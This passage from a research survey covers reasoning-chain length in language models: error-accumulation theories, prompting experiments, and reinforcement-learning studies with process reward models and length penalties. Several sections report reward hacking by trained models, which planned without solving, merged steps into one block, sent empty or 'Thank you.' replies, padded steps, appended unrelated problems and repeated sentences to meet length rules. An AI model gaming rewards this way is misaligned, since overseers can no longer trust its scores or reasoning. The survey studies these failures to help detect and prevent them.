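According to the theory, the ideal number of options per choice is *e*^(*d*/2), or about 4.5 here. Splitting a task into choices with fewer options than that makes the bound worse. Small tasks may not need splitting. With only four possible answers, a single choice has a bound of 2.5, compared with 3.2 for two choices between two options. This would explain why long reasoning can lower accuracy on easy questions.

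Nadgir and colleagues dispute the claim that harder tasks are necessarily the ones with longer chains. In their theory, the largest gain from reasoning depends on the number of answers, *K*, and on *d*, but not on the number of steps. But the best number of choices, 2 ln(*K*)/*d*, also rises with the number of answers, so the two theories are closer than they seem. They differ mainly in how fast the best length grows. In Nadgir and colleagues' theory, squaring the number of answers only doubles the best number of choices.

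The researchers used image classification experiments to support their prediction of how error scales. When they grouped image classes by meaning, error grew with the number of groups roughly as predicted, but it stayed about the same when they grouped the classes at random. These results are some evidence about single choices, but weaker evidence about written reasoning, where several chains can reach the same answer and a later step can correct an earlier one.

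### Why long chains fail

In the theory by Wu and colleagues, dividing a given task into steps of equal size makes every step equally risky, whether it comes first or last. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that later steps are riskier because the model's attention to earlier results weakens as the chain grows. They propose an error rate at step *i* of:

*ε*(*i*) = *ε*₀ + 0.001*i*

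They tested this on puzzles that require a sequence of exact moves. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 78% of puzzles that needed at least 10 moves, 34% of those that needed at least 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. Success fell faster than it would if every move had the same risk of error, in which case 78% at 10 moves would imply 47% (0.78³) at 30 and 29% (0.78⁵) at 50. With *ε*₀ at about 0.02, the rising error rate gives roughly 35% at 30 moves and 11% at 50.

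That fits well, but puzzles with more moves may also have harder moves. The number of moves also depends on the puzzle, so the decline doesn't show that a longer chain is worse for the same puzzle. The proposed mechanism is uncertain too. Guo and colleagues measured how much the model's attention spread out, and this spread accounted for only about 11% of the increase in error that their formula requires. They attribute the rest to a decline in attention to key earlier text, which they did not measure separately.

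They also prompted models to reason for longer, which raised accuracy by 0.8 points, and fine-tuned models on traces of the best length, which raised it by 0.9 points. They take these small gains as evidence of a limit in the architecture, because they would expect prompting to add more than 10 points if the cause were the model's preference for short chains. But they chose the 10-point threshold themselves, and Wu and colleagues never predicted it. Error accumulation implies that a longer chain helps only a model whose chains are too short.

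Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, compare generating a chain of thought to training a model. Each step moves the reasoning towards a solution, much as each training update moves a model towards lower error. A chain that is too short "underfits" and one that is too long "overfits", and the best length is in between. In their analysis, the random noise in the process is inversely proportional to length.

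This theory is harder to test because its basic quantity is the distance from a partial chain to the nearest complete solution. Gan and colleagues describe their definitions as theoretical tools rather than functions that anyone can compute. Their theory predicts that length settles at an intermediate value, but the other theories predict this too, so the prediction can't distinguish between them.

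Padding could help separate two of the explanations. Researchers could insert true but irrelevant remarks into the middle of a chain and have the model continue. If the number of steps matters only because each step might contain a mistake, the later steps should be as reliable as they would be without the remarks. If a longer chain weakens the model's attention to earlier results, the later steps should be less reliable. In that case, B's remark about dozens would do harm even though it is true, and a relevance score would detect a problem that a validity check would miss.

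None of these theories fully covers self-correction. Wu and colleagues count checking and backtracking as further ways to divide a task, but a model that finds its own mistake lowers a risk that earlier steps created. For example, Du and colleagues saw a model find and correct a sign error.

### Adding steps to examples

The clearest early evidence for longer chains came from experiments with prompts. In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to add steps to the worked examples shown to a model before each question. The added steps restated the question, explained a word, summarised progress, checked the answer or wrote an equation. Most of their tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. These are some of the results with automatically written examples.

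| Task | Original examples | With added steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 65.8% | 78.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 65.3% | 70.3% |
| Tracking coin flips | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Algebra questions (AQuA) | 65.0% | 64.0% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 73.5% | 71.2% |

Accuracy rose in 13 of 16 comparisons across automatic and hand-written examples. Jin and colleagues describe a roughly linear relationship between steps and accuracy, but they added at most six steps, and accuracy could fall beyond that. They also reported each dataset's result at its best number of steps, which makes the gains look larger.

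The researchers say that the extra steps added no new information. They added no facts about the problem, but an equation or a check gives the model a procedure to copy, so the longer examples were also better ones. Worked examples weren't necessary for a large gain. Adding "you must think more steps" to a plain instruction raised accuracy on GSM8K from 64.1% to 76.1%, but made no difference on three of the other seven datasets.

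Shortening the examples by having GPT-4 merge randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring sentences lowered accuracy to about the level of a prompt with no examples. Lee and Yu lost little accuracy when they compressed chains, but they chose steps that contributed little. Jin and colleagues chose sentences at random, and they shortened the examples rather than the chain that the model would use to reach its answer.

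The later paper *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) suggests that accuracy depends on the number of tokens rather than the number of steps. Researchers told models to reason in bullet points, without spaces, using only numbers, or in Chinese. Almost all the prompts fell on the same curve of accuracy against token count, with shorter reasoning less accurate. The default chains could still be made much shorter with little loss of accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B was a partial exception on competition problems, where more of the prompts fell below the curve.

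If accuracy depends mainly on the number of tokens, putting the same reasoning into fewer bullet points doesn't improve a response. But each prompt still asked the model to solve the problem, so a response with more tokens probably also contained more of the solution. The result therefore doesn't show that any text of the right length would work as well.

### Forcing a model to stop or continue

An instruction to be brief lets the model plan a shorter argument. Researchers can also control length while the model is writing. They can cut a chain off at a token limit and demand an answer, stop it when its answer seems settled, or remove the signal that ends the reasoning and add a word such as "Wait" to make the model continue. When the experimenter sets the length, a mistake can't have made the chain long, as may have happened with the longest chains that Hassid and colleagues sampled.

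However, a hard limit on length tends to underestimate how well a model could do with a short chain that it had planned. Suppose a limit cuts A off after "12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups of three". The model then has to guess the price or do the last calculation without writing it down. If it had known that it had room for one step, it might have written "(12 ÷ 3) × 2 = 8".

Forced continuation can also give misleading results. Once a model has reached an answer, further reasoning can only confirm it or change it. Suppose continuing changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones and 10% of wrong answers to right ones.

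| Accuracy before continuing | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 5% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 4% | 2% | 78% |

In both rows, the model corrects wrong answers at twice the rate that it changes right ones to wrong. Continuing still lowers accuracy in the second row because there are fewer wrong answers to correct. At these rates, continuing raises accuracy if it starts below 67% and lowers it if it starts above. The same intervention could therefore appear to show overthinking on an easy benchmark and too little thinking on a hard one.

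A continuation that the model didn't generate may also be unusual text for it. Adding "Wait" after a correct answer suggests that something is wrong, so the model may look for a mistake that isn't there. In training text and in the model's own chains, the word more often follows a real doubt. To separate the effect of this suggestion from the effect of length, researchers could do a second set of runs with a neutral phrase of the same length.

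*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys findings relevant to when a model should stop reasoning. It reports that reflection mostly confirms an answer rather than changing it, which suggests that stopping soon after the first answer would usually do little harm. It also reports that models reason for longer as problems become more complex, but then reason less on the hardest ones, even when they have tokens left. Forcing a model to continue may be most useful on those hardest problems.

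The survey also reports that a chain's length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than how much computation the problem needs. If so, the length a model produces is a poor guide to the best length. Training can also change the length a model produces, as later sections discuss.

### Relevant examples that are wrong

Researchers have also run controlled tests of relevance, mostly by altering worked examples. Boshi Wang and others (2023) gave models examples whose steps were invalid but relevant to the question and in a sensible order. These examples kept most of the benefit of valid ones. Jin and colleagues summarise the result as showing that relevance and order matter more than accuracy.

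They ran their own related test by scrambling the numbers in the examples. In one, Wendy has 66 pictures but puts 89 of them in one album. The solution then starts from 54 pictures and contradicts its own figures, though every sentence is still about sharing pictures among albums. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step", no examples | 91.5% | 64.1% |
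| Automatic examples | 94.0% | 65.8% |
| Automatic examples, scrambled | 92.5% | 63.5% |
| Examples with added steps | 97.2% | 78.8% |
| Examples with added steps, scrambled | 95.7% | 75.2% |

The ordinary examples raised the GSM8K score by only 1.7 points over a prompt without examples, so there was little benefit to lose. Scrambling them lowered the score by 2.3 points. The examples with added steps are more informative because they helped more. Even when scrambled, they beat the prompt without examples by 11.1 points, so most of their benefit didn't depend on correct numbers. The model presumably copied the kinds of steps it saw.

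In another test, Jin and colleagues put a single mistake in each example, such as "10 + 8 = 48" where the sum should have been 10 + 38. The next sentence gave the correct sum, so this was a mild test of invalid reasoning. The mistakes had little effect on arithmetic, but on logic problems such as tracking coin flips, one wrong result often disrupted the whole chain. The researchers conclude that a chain's length matters more than its accuracy, which is too strong given their results on logic problems.

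Errors can also matter less in a worked example than in a response. If a worked example for the pens question contains "12 ÷ 3 = 5 groups, and 5 × 2 = 10, so $10", a model can still learn from it to divide into groups and multiply by the price. If the model writes the same thing in its own response, its answer is $2 too high. These experiments show that relevance without validity can be enough to teach a format. They don't show that a relevant but invalid response is good, or that a relevance score would be a safe reward.

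### Irrelevant material in the question

Another way to test relevance is to add an irrelevant fact to the problem instead of changing the chain. For example, the pens question could mention that five of the pens are blue. A model that multiplies by five has treated that fact as relevant, and a judge might miss the error because the number came from the question.

*Same Task, More Tokens* (2024) ran a broader test, lengthening the input while keeping the task the same. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and chain-of-thought prompting generally did not prevent this. The prompting raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Mistral models in most cases, but only GPT-4's gain increased with input length. It raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on short inputs but lowered it on long ones. All these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

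A longer input gives the model more text to search and more chances to use the wrong fact, so this design can't separate the effect of distraction from the effect of length. Adding one short fact about blue pens would isolate distraction better, especially if the control question had an equally long sentence that repeated the price.

Such a test could also reveal a problem with scoring relevance step by step. A careful response might include the sentence "the colour of the pens doesn't affect the price" before the division. A judge could mark that sentence as irrelevant, even though it identifies a distracting detail and correctly rules it out.

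## Training that favoured few steps by accident

A reward can lead a model to use fewer steps even when nobody intended it to. This can result from the formula that converts step scores into a training signal, from something the process reward model (PRM) fails to detect, or from a reward that checks only the final answer. Small changes to that formula can also increase the number of steps.

### Adding up the step scores

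In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using a PRM's scores as the reward. In each round of training, the model wrote eight responses to each of 64 competition mathematics problems, and the researchers then updated it once. Blank lines separated the steps in each response. The PRM, trained on human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, gave good steps positive scores and bad steps negative ones.

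Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the rewards that come after it as well as its own. If *r*ᵢ is the PRM's score for step *i*, the credit for step *t* in a response with *n* steps is:

credit for step *t* = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + … + *γ*ⁿ⁻ᵗ*r*ₙ

The discount factor *γ* can reduce the weight of later steps. When *γ* is 1, the credit is the sum of the scores from step *t* to the end.

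A sum like this has no upper limit, so long responses do well when the step scores are positive. If a PRM scored every step in the pens example at 0.9, response A's two steps would add up to 1.8 and response B's five to 4.5. B's restatement and its remark about dozens would both raise its total.

Cheng and colleagues show how the rule assigned credit to the steps of a real response about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with several mistakes. The table sets *γ* to 1 and leaves out the comparison with other responses. Its last column shows the credit under the researchers' alternative, described below.

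| Step | Part | PRM score | Credit, sum | Credit, minimum form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
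| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Training on the summed rewards makes the three planning steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, including the two that the PRM scored highly. The easiest way for the model to increase its reward is to plan and then stop.

That was the first of three failures the researchers saw. One model was asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression and wrote seven steps with headings, each describing something to do, such as applying a known identity or adding up the results, but it never calculated the answer. A relevance judge would probably have given this response full marks, since every step was about the problem.

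Training with the sum collapsed after 25 rounds. By round 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

### Crediting the worst step

To fix this, the researchers define the value of a response as its lowest step score. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that score as its credit, and later steps receive zero. In the example above, the lowest score is −0.70, so steps 1 to 7 would each get −0.70 and the last two would get zero.

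In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate this by reweighting the scores and then adding them up as before:

*r*ᵢ\* = *r*ᵢ × exp(−*r*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(−*r*ⱼ/*T*)

Low scores get large weights, and as *T* approaches zero, only the lowest score counts. The last column of the table uses *T* = 1, a loose approximation, while the training runs used 0.1. Even at *T* = 1, planning no longer gets any reward, and step 5, the first mistake, gets the largest penalty.

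The table below gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks. In the last column, the researchers combined the PRM with answer checks on a tenth of the problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer checks only | PRM only, minimum form | PRM and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

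The minimum clearly fixed the early collapse. The runs with a PRM also needed only about 30% as many rounds as the answer-only run to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. The combined method's 5-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less certain, because 4.5 of those points come from one small test, AMC23. The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't include any later decline.

Ranking responses by their lowest step score favours short ones, as an earlier section showed. These results are compatible with that because they compare the minimum with a sum. Every extra step that scores above zero raises the sum, but adding a step cannot raise the minimum. Using the minimum also attributes a low score to the worst step and what led up to it, which helps in deciding what to change within a response.

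The tilt towards short responses persists in training because removing a step can't lower the minimum score if the other scores stay the same. Using the minimum therefore protects against padding but not against leaving steps out.

### A baseline that charged for each step

The second failure came from how responses were compared. Standard group-relative training subtracts one average from each response's reward. Cheng and colleagues instead tried subtracting a step-level baseline, the average score per step in the other responses, at every step.

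Leaving out the answer check and setting *γ* to 1, their formula for step *t* of response *i* is:

advantage = Σⱼ₌ₜ (*r*ᵢ,ⱼ\* − *b*ᵢ)

*b*ᵢ = average, over the other responses *k*, of (Σₗ *r*ₖ,ₗ\* / number of steps in *k*)

Suppose a group contains just two responses, one with 2 steps and one with 6, and the PRM gives every step a score of 1. The reweighting divides by the number of steps when all the scores are equal, so each step is worth 1/2 in the short response and 1/6 in the long one. Both responses total 1. The baseline for the short response is the long one's average, 1/6, and the baseline for the long response is 1/2. If the algorithm subtracts the baseline once per step, the first step of each response gets:

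2-step response: 1 − 2 × 1/6 = +0.67

6-step response: 1 − 6 × 1/2 = −2.00

The second step of the short response gets +0.33. The remaining steps of the long one get −1.67, −1.33, −1.00, −0.67 and −0.33. Training would therefore encourage everything in the short response and discourage everything in the long one, even though the PRM detected no fault in either. Each extra step adds another penalty but no reward. Writing the short response as a single step would raise its advantage to +0.83.

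The direction of the bias depends on the sign of the total. If both responses totalled −1 instead, the 2-step response would get −0.67 and the 6-step one +2.00. Under the minimum form, a response with a clearly bad step has a negative total, so the bias towards fewer steps should be strongest once the model writes mostly good steps.

In the actual runs, the model learned to stop writing blank lines. Asked for the median to the base of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32, it wrote a long solution as one unbroken block and answered √545, or about 23.3, instead of 30. The step count had fallen to one, but the response was still long, and the PRM could no longer score its good and bad parts separately. Cheng and colleagues solved this with a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps.

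### Replies with nothing in them

Even after both problems were fixed, training on the PRM alone still failed at around round 270. The PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. This happened in every run that relied only on the PRM.

Cheng and colleagues blame the way the PRM processes text, because its score for each step doesn't depend on whether anything follows. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error and could be a harmless opening to a full solution, so it gets a high score.

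Using the lowest step score as the reward probably contributes too. Suppose a good five-step solution scores 0.95, 0.97, 0.90, 0.96 and 0.98, while "Thank you." scores 0.95. The solution's minimum is 0.90, so the empty reply gets the higher reward. Summing the scores would give the solution 4.76 and the reply 0.95, but it would make the reward easier to exploit by writing more steps rather than fewer.

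A relevance check would be useful here, since any reasonable judge would mark "Thank you." as irrelevant to a geometry problem. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems was also enough to prevent the failure.

### When the step count grew instead

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw models exploit the step count in both directions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a PRM that writes a short explanation and a verdict for each step, followed by a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards was:

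reward = 0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (final verdict, 0 or 1)

With this reward, the average number of steps rose throughout training. In one problem, the model had to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which "17" divides "97". It took 19 steps after 80 rounds of training and 39 after 270. Both solutions gave the correct answer, 70. The later one used nine steps to convert the two numbers to ordinary notation, which the earlier one had done in two. For instance, in the later solution the model wrote the first number as 1 · *b* + 7 in one step and simplified this to *b* + 7 in the next.

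Splitting steps raises the reward only if the PRM rejects at least one, because otherwise the share of accepted steps is 1 however many there are. If the PRM rejects one step and accepts the final answer, a 19-step solution gets a reward of 0.979 and a 39-step solution gets 0.990. Group-relative training can turn even this small gap into a large advantage when the PRM gives every final answer the same verdict, because nothing else then makes the responses' rewards differ.

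The extra steps didn't help. The training reward kept rising, but this design had the lowest test accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues tried with the same PRM. Training with a simpler reward that used only the final verdict gave an average accuracy of 41.1% across three benchmarks.

Another of their designs gave each correct step a reward of 1/*K* and each wrong step −1/*K*, where *K* is the number of steps in the solution. It then subtracted the average over all the steps in the group. With this reward, the model began to put its whole solution into a single step. The researchers explain that more steps dilute the reward for each one, but the subtraction matters as well. Take the 2-step and 6-step responses again, with every step correct. The eight step rewards add up to 2, so their average is 0.25. Before scaling, the first step of each response gets:

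2-step response: 1 − 2 × 0.25 = +0.5

6-step response: 1 − 6 × 0.25 = −0.5

The step-level baseline has essentially the same fault. Two rewards built on the same PRM therefore pushed the step count in opposite directions, and neither change reflected better mathematics.

### When only the answer counts

An answer-only reward doesn't score steps, so it can't directly favour a particular number of them. It also does nothing to preserve the model's reasoning if the model can do equally well without it.

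In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the M-STAR researchers, describe training models at Meta to decide whether content breaks a policy. When the reward depended on matching the correct label, reasoning fell from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until the model gave little more than "True" or "False".

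Performance soon stopped improving under this reward, but other things had changed too, so we can't tell whether the lost reasoning was the cause. The researchers tested the effect of length more directly by adding a reward for reasoning of a target length to a baseline that rewarded accuracy and format. One model's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.54, with heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges, and another's stayed at 0.49. When they also rewarded reasoning that a judge rated highly, both models reached about 0.60. This suggests that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length, although these ranges overlap too.

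The collapse in response length also lowered the measured rate of factual errors, because there were fewer statements to check, but Liu and colleagues found no real improvement in how well the reasoning matched the policy. A relevance score could mislead in the same way, because a one-word answer contains nothing off topic.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports the most extreme case. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a given benchmark. The reward was +3 for a correct choice and −3 for a wrong one, plus or minus up to 1 for format. After about 23,000 rounds of training, the model's responses suddenly grew much longer and the reward dropped. The responses then shrank to nine tokens and stayed at that length, while the reward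 returned to roughly its earlier level.

Accuracy in training therefore seems to have held, since most of the reward depended on choosing correctly. The test results also suggest this, though less directly. This training method scored 72.7%, compared with 71.4% for a version that first learned from examples of reasoning and kept writing coherent explanations. It isn't clear whether the 72.7% is from the model that wrote nine tokens or from a later variant with a penalty for short responses. A model that Mule and colleagues trained to output only the label, without reasoning, scored higher than both, at 77.1%.

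That later variant penalised responses under 600 characters. The model met the requirement by repeating three or four sentences before giving its choice, so the penalty restored the length of its responses without restoring the reasoning.

Collapse is also a concern in audio reasoning, where models answer mostly multiple-choice questions about speech, sounds and music. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) added two terms to an answer-based reward. One scores the reasoning against criteria that a stronger model updates during training, and the other discourages excessive length. They report that reasoning length stabilised, avoiding both "degenerate collapse" and unlimited growth.

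Their model was more accurate than others of similar size, but the effect of keeping the reasoning again can't be isolated, because the new criteria changed what the model wrote as well as how much. The model also scored 4.3 points higher than the best comparable model on questions about perceiving sounds, many of which need little reasoning.

### Why few possible answers may invite collapse

Deciding whether content breaks a policy and choosing between two ideas are both tasks with two possible answers. None of these research groups tested whether having just two answers made collapse more likely, but there are good reasons to expect that it did.

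Suppose the pens question were "Do 12 pens cost more than $7?" Responses A, B and C would all be right, and so would D, which calculates $24. A bare "Yes" would earn the same reward. With only two possible answers, the reward is weak evidence of good reasoning. A model that reasons badly may do no better than one that guesses, so training may do little to preserve the reasoning.

Guessing also works often enough for training to reinforce it. In Mule and colleagues' reward, a correctly formatted nine-token reply that picks an option at random earns +1 on average, while a response that reaches the 3,600-token limit before giving an answer earns −3 or less. If many of the long responses hit that limit, this may explain why nine-token replies became dominant just after responses had grown so long. On a question with thousands of possible answers, a random guess would almost always be wrong and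 earn about −2. That could still beat an unfinished response, but the reward would not have recovered.

The model can also do better than blind guessing by learning patterns that link the question directly to the label, as the 77.1% result shows. Competition mathematics problems usually offer fewer such shortcuts. Cheng and colleagues' answer-only runs on mathematics were stable, and when Wu and colleagues trained a small model on addition with an answer-only reward, it settled at five steps rather than none. These tasks differ from the others in many ways, so the contrast is only suggestive. A direct test would pose the same problems in two formats, one asking for a number and the other for a yes or no.

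### Signs to watch during training

Step count alone would miss some of these failures and misdescribe others. It helps to track the number of tokens per step as well.

| Failure | Step count | Tokens per step | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting simple steps | Rises | Falls | Usually rises |
| Merging everything into one step | Falls to 1 | Rises sharply | Stays long |
| Empty or polite replies | Falls to 1 or 0 | Very low | Near zero |
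| Giving only the label | Falls | Falls | A few tokens |

A fall in step count with a matching rise in tokens per step suggests that the model has changed only the layout of its reasoning. If both fall, the model has left out text that it may or may not have needed.

The clearest sign of an exploit is a training reward that rises while accuracy on held-out problems stays flat or falls. Researchers can record whether answers are correct even when the reward doesn't use this information, as Cheng and colleagues did in their PRM-only runs. In another of Rahman and colleagues' runs, the model learned to follow a failed solution with an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM gave these responses the maximum score while accuracy on the benchmarks fell to nearly zero. Requiring exactly one final answer, with nothing after it, stopped this.

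Overall accuracy can hide a loss of reasoning, so it helps to report results for hard problems separately. The best ones to use are problems the model can't solve when it has to answer immediately. If a model scores 70% on a test both with and without its reasoning, the test can't show whether losing the reasoning does any harm. Overall accuracy can also hide differences between kinds of problem. On the hardest pairs of research ideas, the answer-only method that Mule and colleagues used chose correctly 79% of the time when the better idea had the longer description, but only 59% when it had the shorter one.

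Correct responses need monitoring too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in a run that also used answer checks, long and repetitive responses began to pass those checks at round 361, and training had collapsed by round 365. Before round 361, no correct response had been highly repetitive or had reached the length limit, so even a few would have been a warning. Withholding the reward from repetitive responses did little to help, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words. Monitoring also has to be frequent, since the collapse took only four rounds. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 50 rounds, and a check at the same interval could easily have come too late.

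## Training that rewards brevity on purpose

The models in the last section lost steps because rewards meant to improve their reasoning were flawed. Developers also shorten reasoning deliberately, usually by adding a length term to an outcome reward. This reliably shortens responses, often by a third or more, and average accuracy on mathematics usually changes little. Losses in accuracy are easier to find on coding and general-knowledge tests, and in runs where the length penalty is too strong. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

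### Ways to reward a short response

In the table below, *y* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *L* is the response's length in thousands of tokens. The designers choose *λ*, *α* and *β*.

| Design | Reward for one response |
|---|---|
| Penalty on every response | *y* − *λL* |
| Penalty on correct responses only | *y* × (1 − *λL*) |
| Hard token limit | *y* if the response finishes within the limit, otherwise 0 |
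| Target set by the shortest correct response | *αy* − *β* × (distance of *L* from the target) |
| Conciseness score *s* from a judge, 1 to 10 | *y* × *s*/10 |

When every response is penalized for length, a short wrong answer earns more than a long wrong one, so the best policy on a question the model can't solve is to guess at once. Yet when He et al. trained Qwen3 models with this kind of reward, Qwen3-4B's responses at first got shorter without losing accuracy, but later their average length rose again, mostly because the wrong ones grew longer. The researchers suspect that continued pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution and left it writing incoherent text.

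Limiting the penalty to correct responses removes the incentive to guess quickly, because every wrong answer earns zero. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use this design but measure length relative to the other correct responses to the same question:

reward = *y* × (1 − *α* × sigmoid(*z*))

*z* = (*L* − mean correct length) / standard deviation of correct lengths

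The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Since *α* is below 1, a correct response of any length earns more than a wrong one. Comparing lengths only among responses to the same question also avoids penalising the longer answers that hard questions need.

Training can reward brevity through a hard limit on response length, without a length term in the reward. *Learning When to Stop* (Ning, Kuo and Gomes, 2025) describes an earlier method, ThinkPrune, that cut off responses at a maximum length. A response that was cut off usually had no answer to check, so it earned no reward. The developers then lowered the limit in stages, which gave the model time to adapt.

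*ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses the length of the shortest correct response as the target. One of its settings is *α* = 2 and *β* = 1 per thousand tokens. If a model writes four responses and the shorter of the two correct ones has 3,000 tokens, the target is 3,000 tokens.

| Response | Penalty on every response, 2*y* − *L* | Target of 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | −1 | 2 |
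| Correct, 6,000 tokens | −4 | −1 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −2 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −4 | −1 |

The quick wrong answer ties with the best response under the plain penalty but ranks last under the target, because missing the target length in either direction lowers the reward. Even with the target, a correct response that is 3,000 tokens too long gets no more reward than a wrong one that is 1,000 tokens too long.

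If none of the responses is correct, the target becomes their average length. When Yi and colleagues instead used the length of the shortest response as the target in those cases, training collapsed within 100 rounds, even though the reward still included correctness.

All these designs give one reward to the whole response. A step-level penalty would apply only to unnecessary steps. In the pens example, it would penalise response B's restatement and its remark about dozens, but not its division. This would require a reliable way to identify unnecessary steps, and the judges that Du and colleagues tested were poor at recognising which steps changed the outcome.

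### How much accuracy a penalty can trade away

A length penalty sets an exchange rate between tokens and correct answers, whether or not its designers think of it that way. Suppose a model can answer a set of questions with 8,000 tokens each and an accuracy of 0.80, or with 2,000 tokens each and an accuracy of 0.70. If every response carries the penalty, the average rewards are:

long: 0.80 − 8*λ*

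short: 0.70 − 2*λ*

The short responses earn more once 6*λ* exceeds 0.10, which happens when *λ* is above 0.0167 per thousand tokens. If only correct responses carry the penalty, and they are as long on average as the wrong ones, the rewards are:

long: 0.80 × (1 − 8*λ*) = 0.80 − 6.4*λ*

short: 0.70 × (1 − 2*λ*) = 0.70 − 1.4*λ*

The threshold rises only to 0.02. At that rate, a correct response of 8,000 tokens still earns 0.84 and a wrong one earns nothing, so no wrong answer earns more than a correct one. Even so, the more accurate way of answering no longer has the higher average reward.

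Limiting the penalty to correct responses helps more on hard questions. If the same cut in length lowered accuracy from 0.20 to 0.10, the threshold would be about 0.071, because most of the long responses would be wrong and carry no penalty.

Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty preserves accuracy, but only in an idealised setting where the model can learn to answer every question correctly. Such a model can give its shortest correct response to each question without losing accuracy.

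Ning and colleagues tried to rule out the trade by centring the penalty. They started from the length penalty that the developers of the Kimi k1.5 model had used, applied it only to correct responses, and shifted it so that its average was zero:

length term = −*λ* × (*L* − mean correct length) / (longest − shortest correct length)

Because these terms add up to zero, a group's total reward can rise only if more of its answers are right. The researchers still found that the penalty alone could shorten reasoning and lower accuracy.

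This is probably because training compares the responses within a group, and a short correct response still gets more credit than a long correct one. If the model in the example above used the two lengths equally often, centring the linear penalty on correct responses would raise the threshold only from 0.02 to about 0.022. When every response in a group is correct, centring changes nothing, because group-relative training already subtracts the mean.

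### Why a tiny penalty can have a large effect

Choosing a very small *λ* doesn't solve the problem in standard group-relative training. Suppose a group has four correct responses of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. Their rewards are 1 − 2*λ*, 1 − 4*λ*, 1 − 6*λ* and 1 − 8*λ*, with a mean of 1 − 5*λ* and a standard deviation of about 2.24*λ*. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels *λ*:

| Length | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
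|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +3*λ* | +1.34 |
| 4,000 | +*λ* | +0.45 |
| 6,000 | −*λ* | −0.45 |
| 8,000 | −3*λ* | −1.34 |

The advantages are the same whether *λ* is 0.1 or 0.0001. If the 8,000-token response were wrong instead, correctness would account for most of the spread. With *λ* = 0.01 and a penalty on correct responses only, the advantages would be +0.63, +0.58, +0.53 and −1.73. The gap between the 2,000-token and 6,000-token responses would be 0.10, compared with 1.79 when all four are correct. Changing the coefficient therefore has little effect on questions the model always solves. Groups for those questions also contain no wrong answers that could show responses are getting too short.

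Arora and Zanette noticed this in their own method. If the rewards in an all-correct group are evenly spread between 1 − *α* and 1, dividing by the standard deviation gives the shortest response an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, for any *α*. When they used this division, length and accuracy both fell sharply. They left it out so that a smaller penalty would have a smaller effect.

The coefficient on a length penalty can be small. In their final method, Ning and colleagues set it to *λ* = 0.0001 and applied the penalty only when every response in a group was correct. On all other questions, they rewarded longer reasoning with a coefficient of 0.1. One model's reasoning fell from 8.0 tokens to 3.8, while its accuracy on grade-school problems stayed at about 50%. A second model's reasoning fell from 10.3 tokens to 3.9, and its accuracy dropped from 51.4% to 48.1%.

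These models reason by passing internal vectors forward instead of writing text, so the result is more about the reward than about chains of thought. Group-relative training software also often adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which would weaken a penalty this small.
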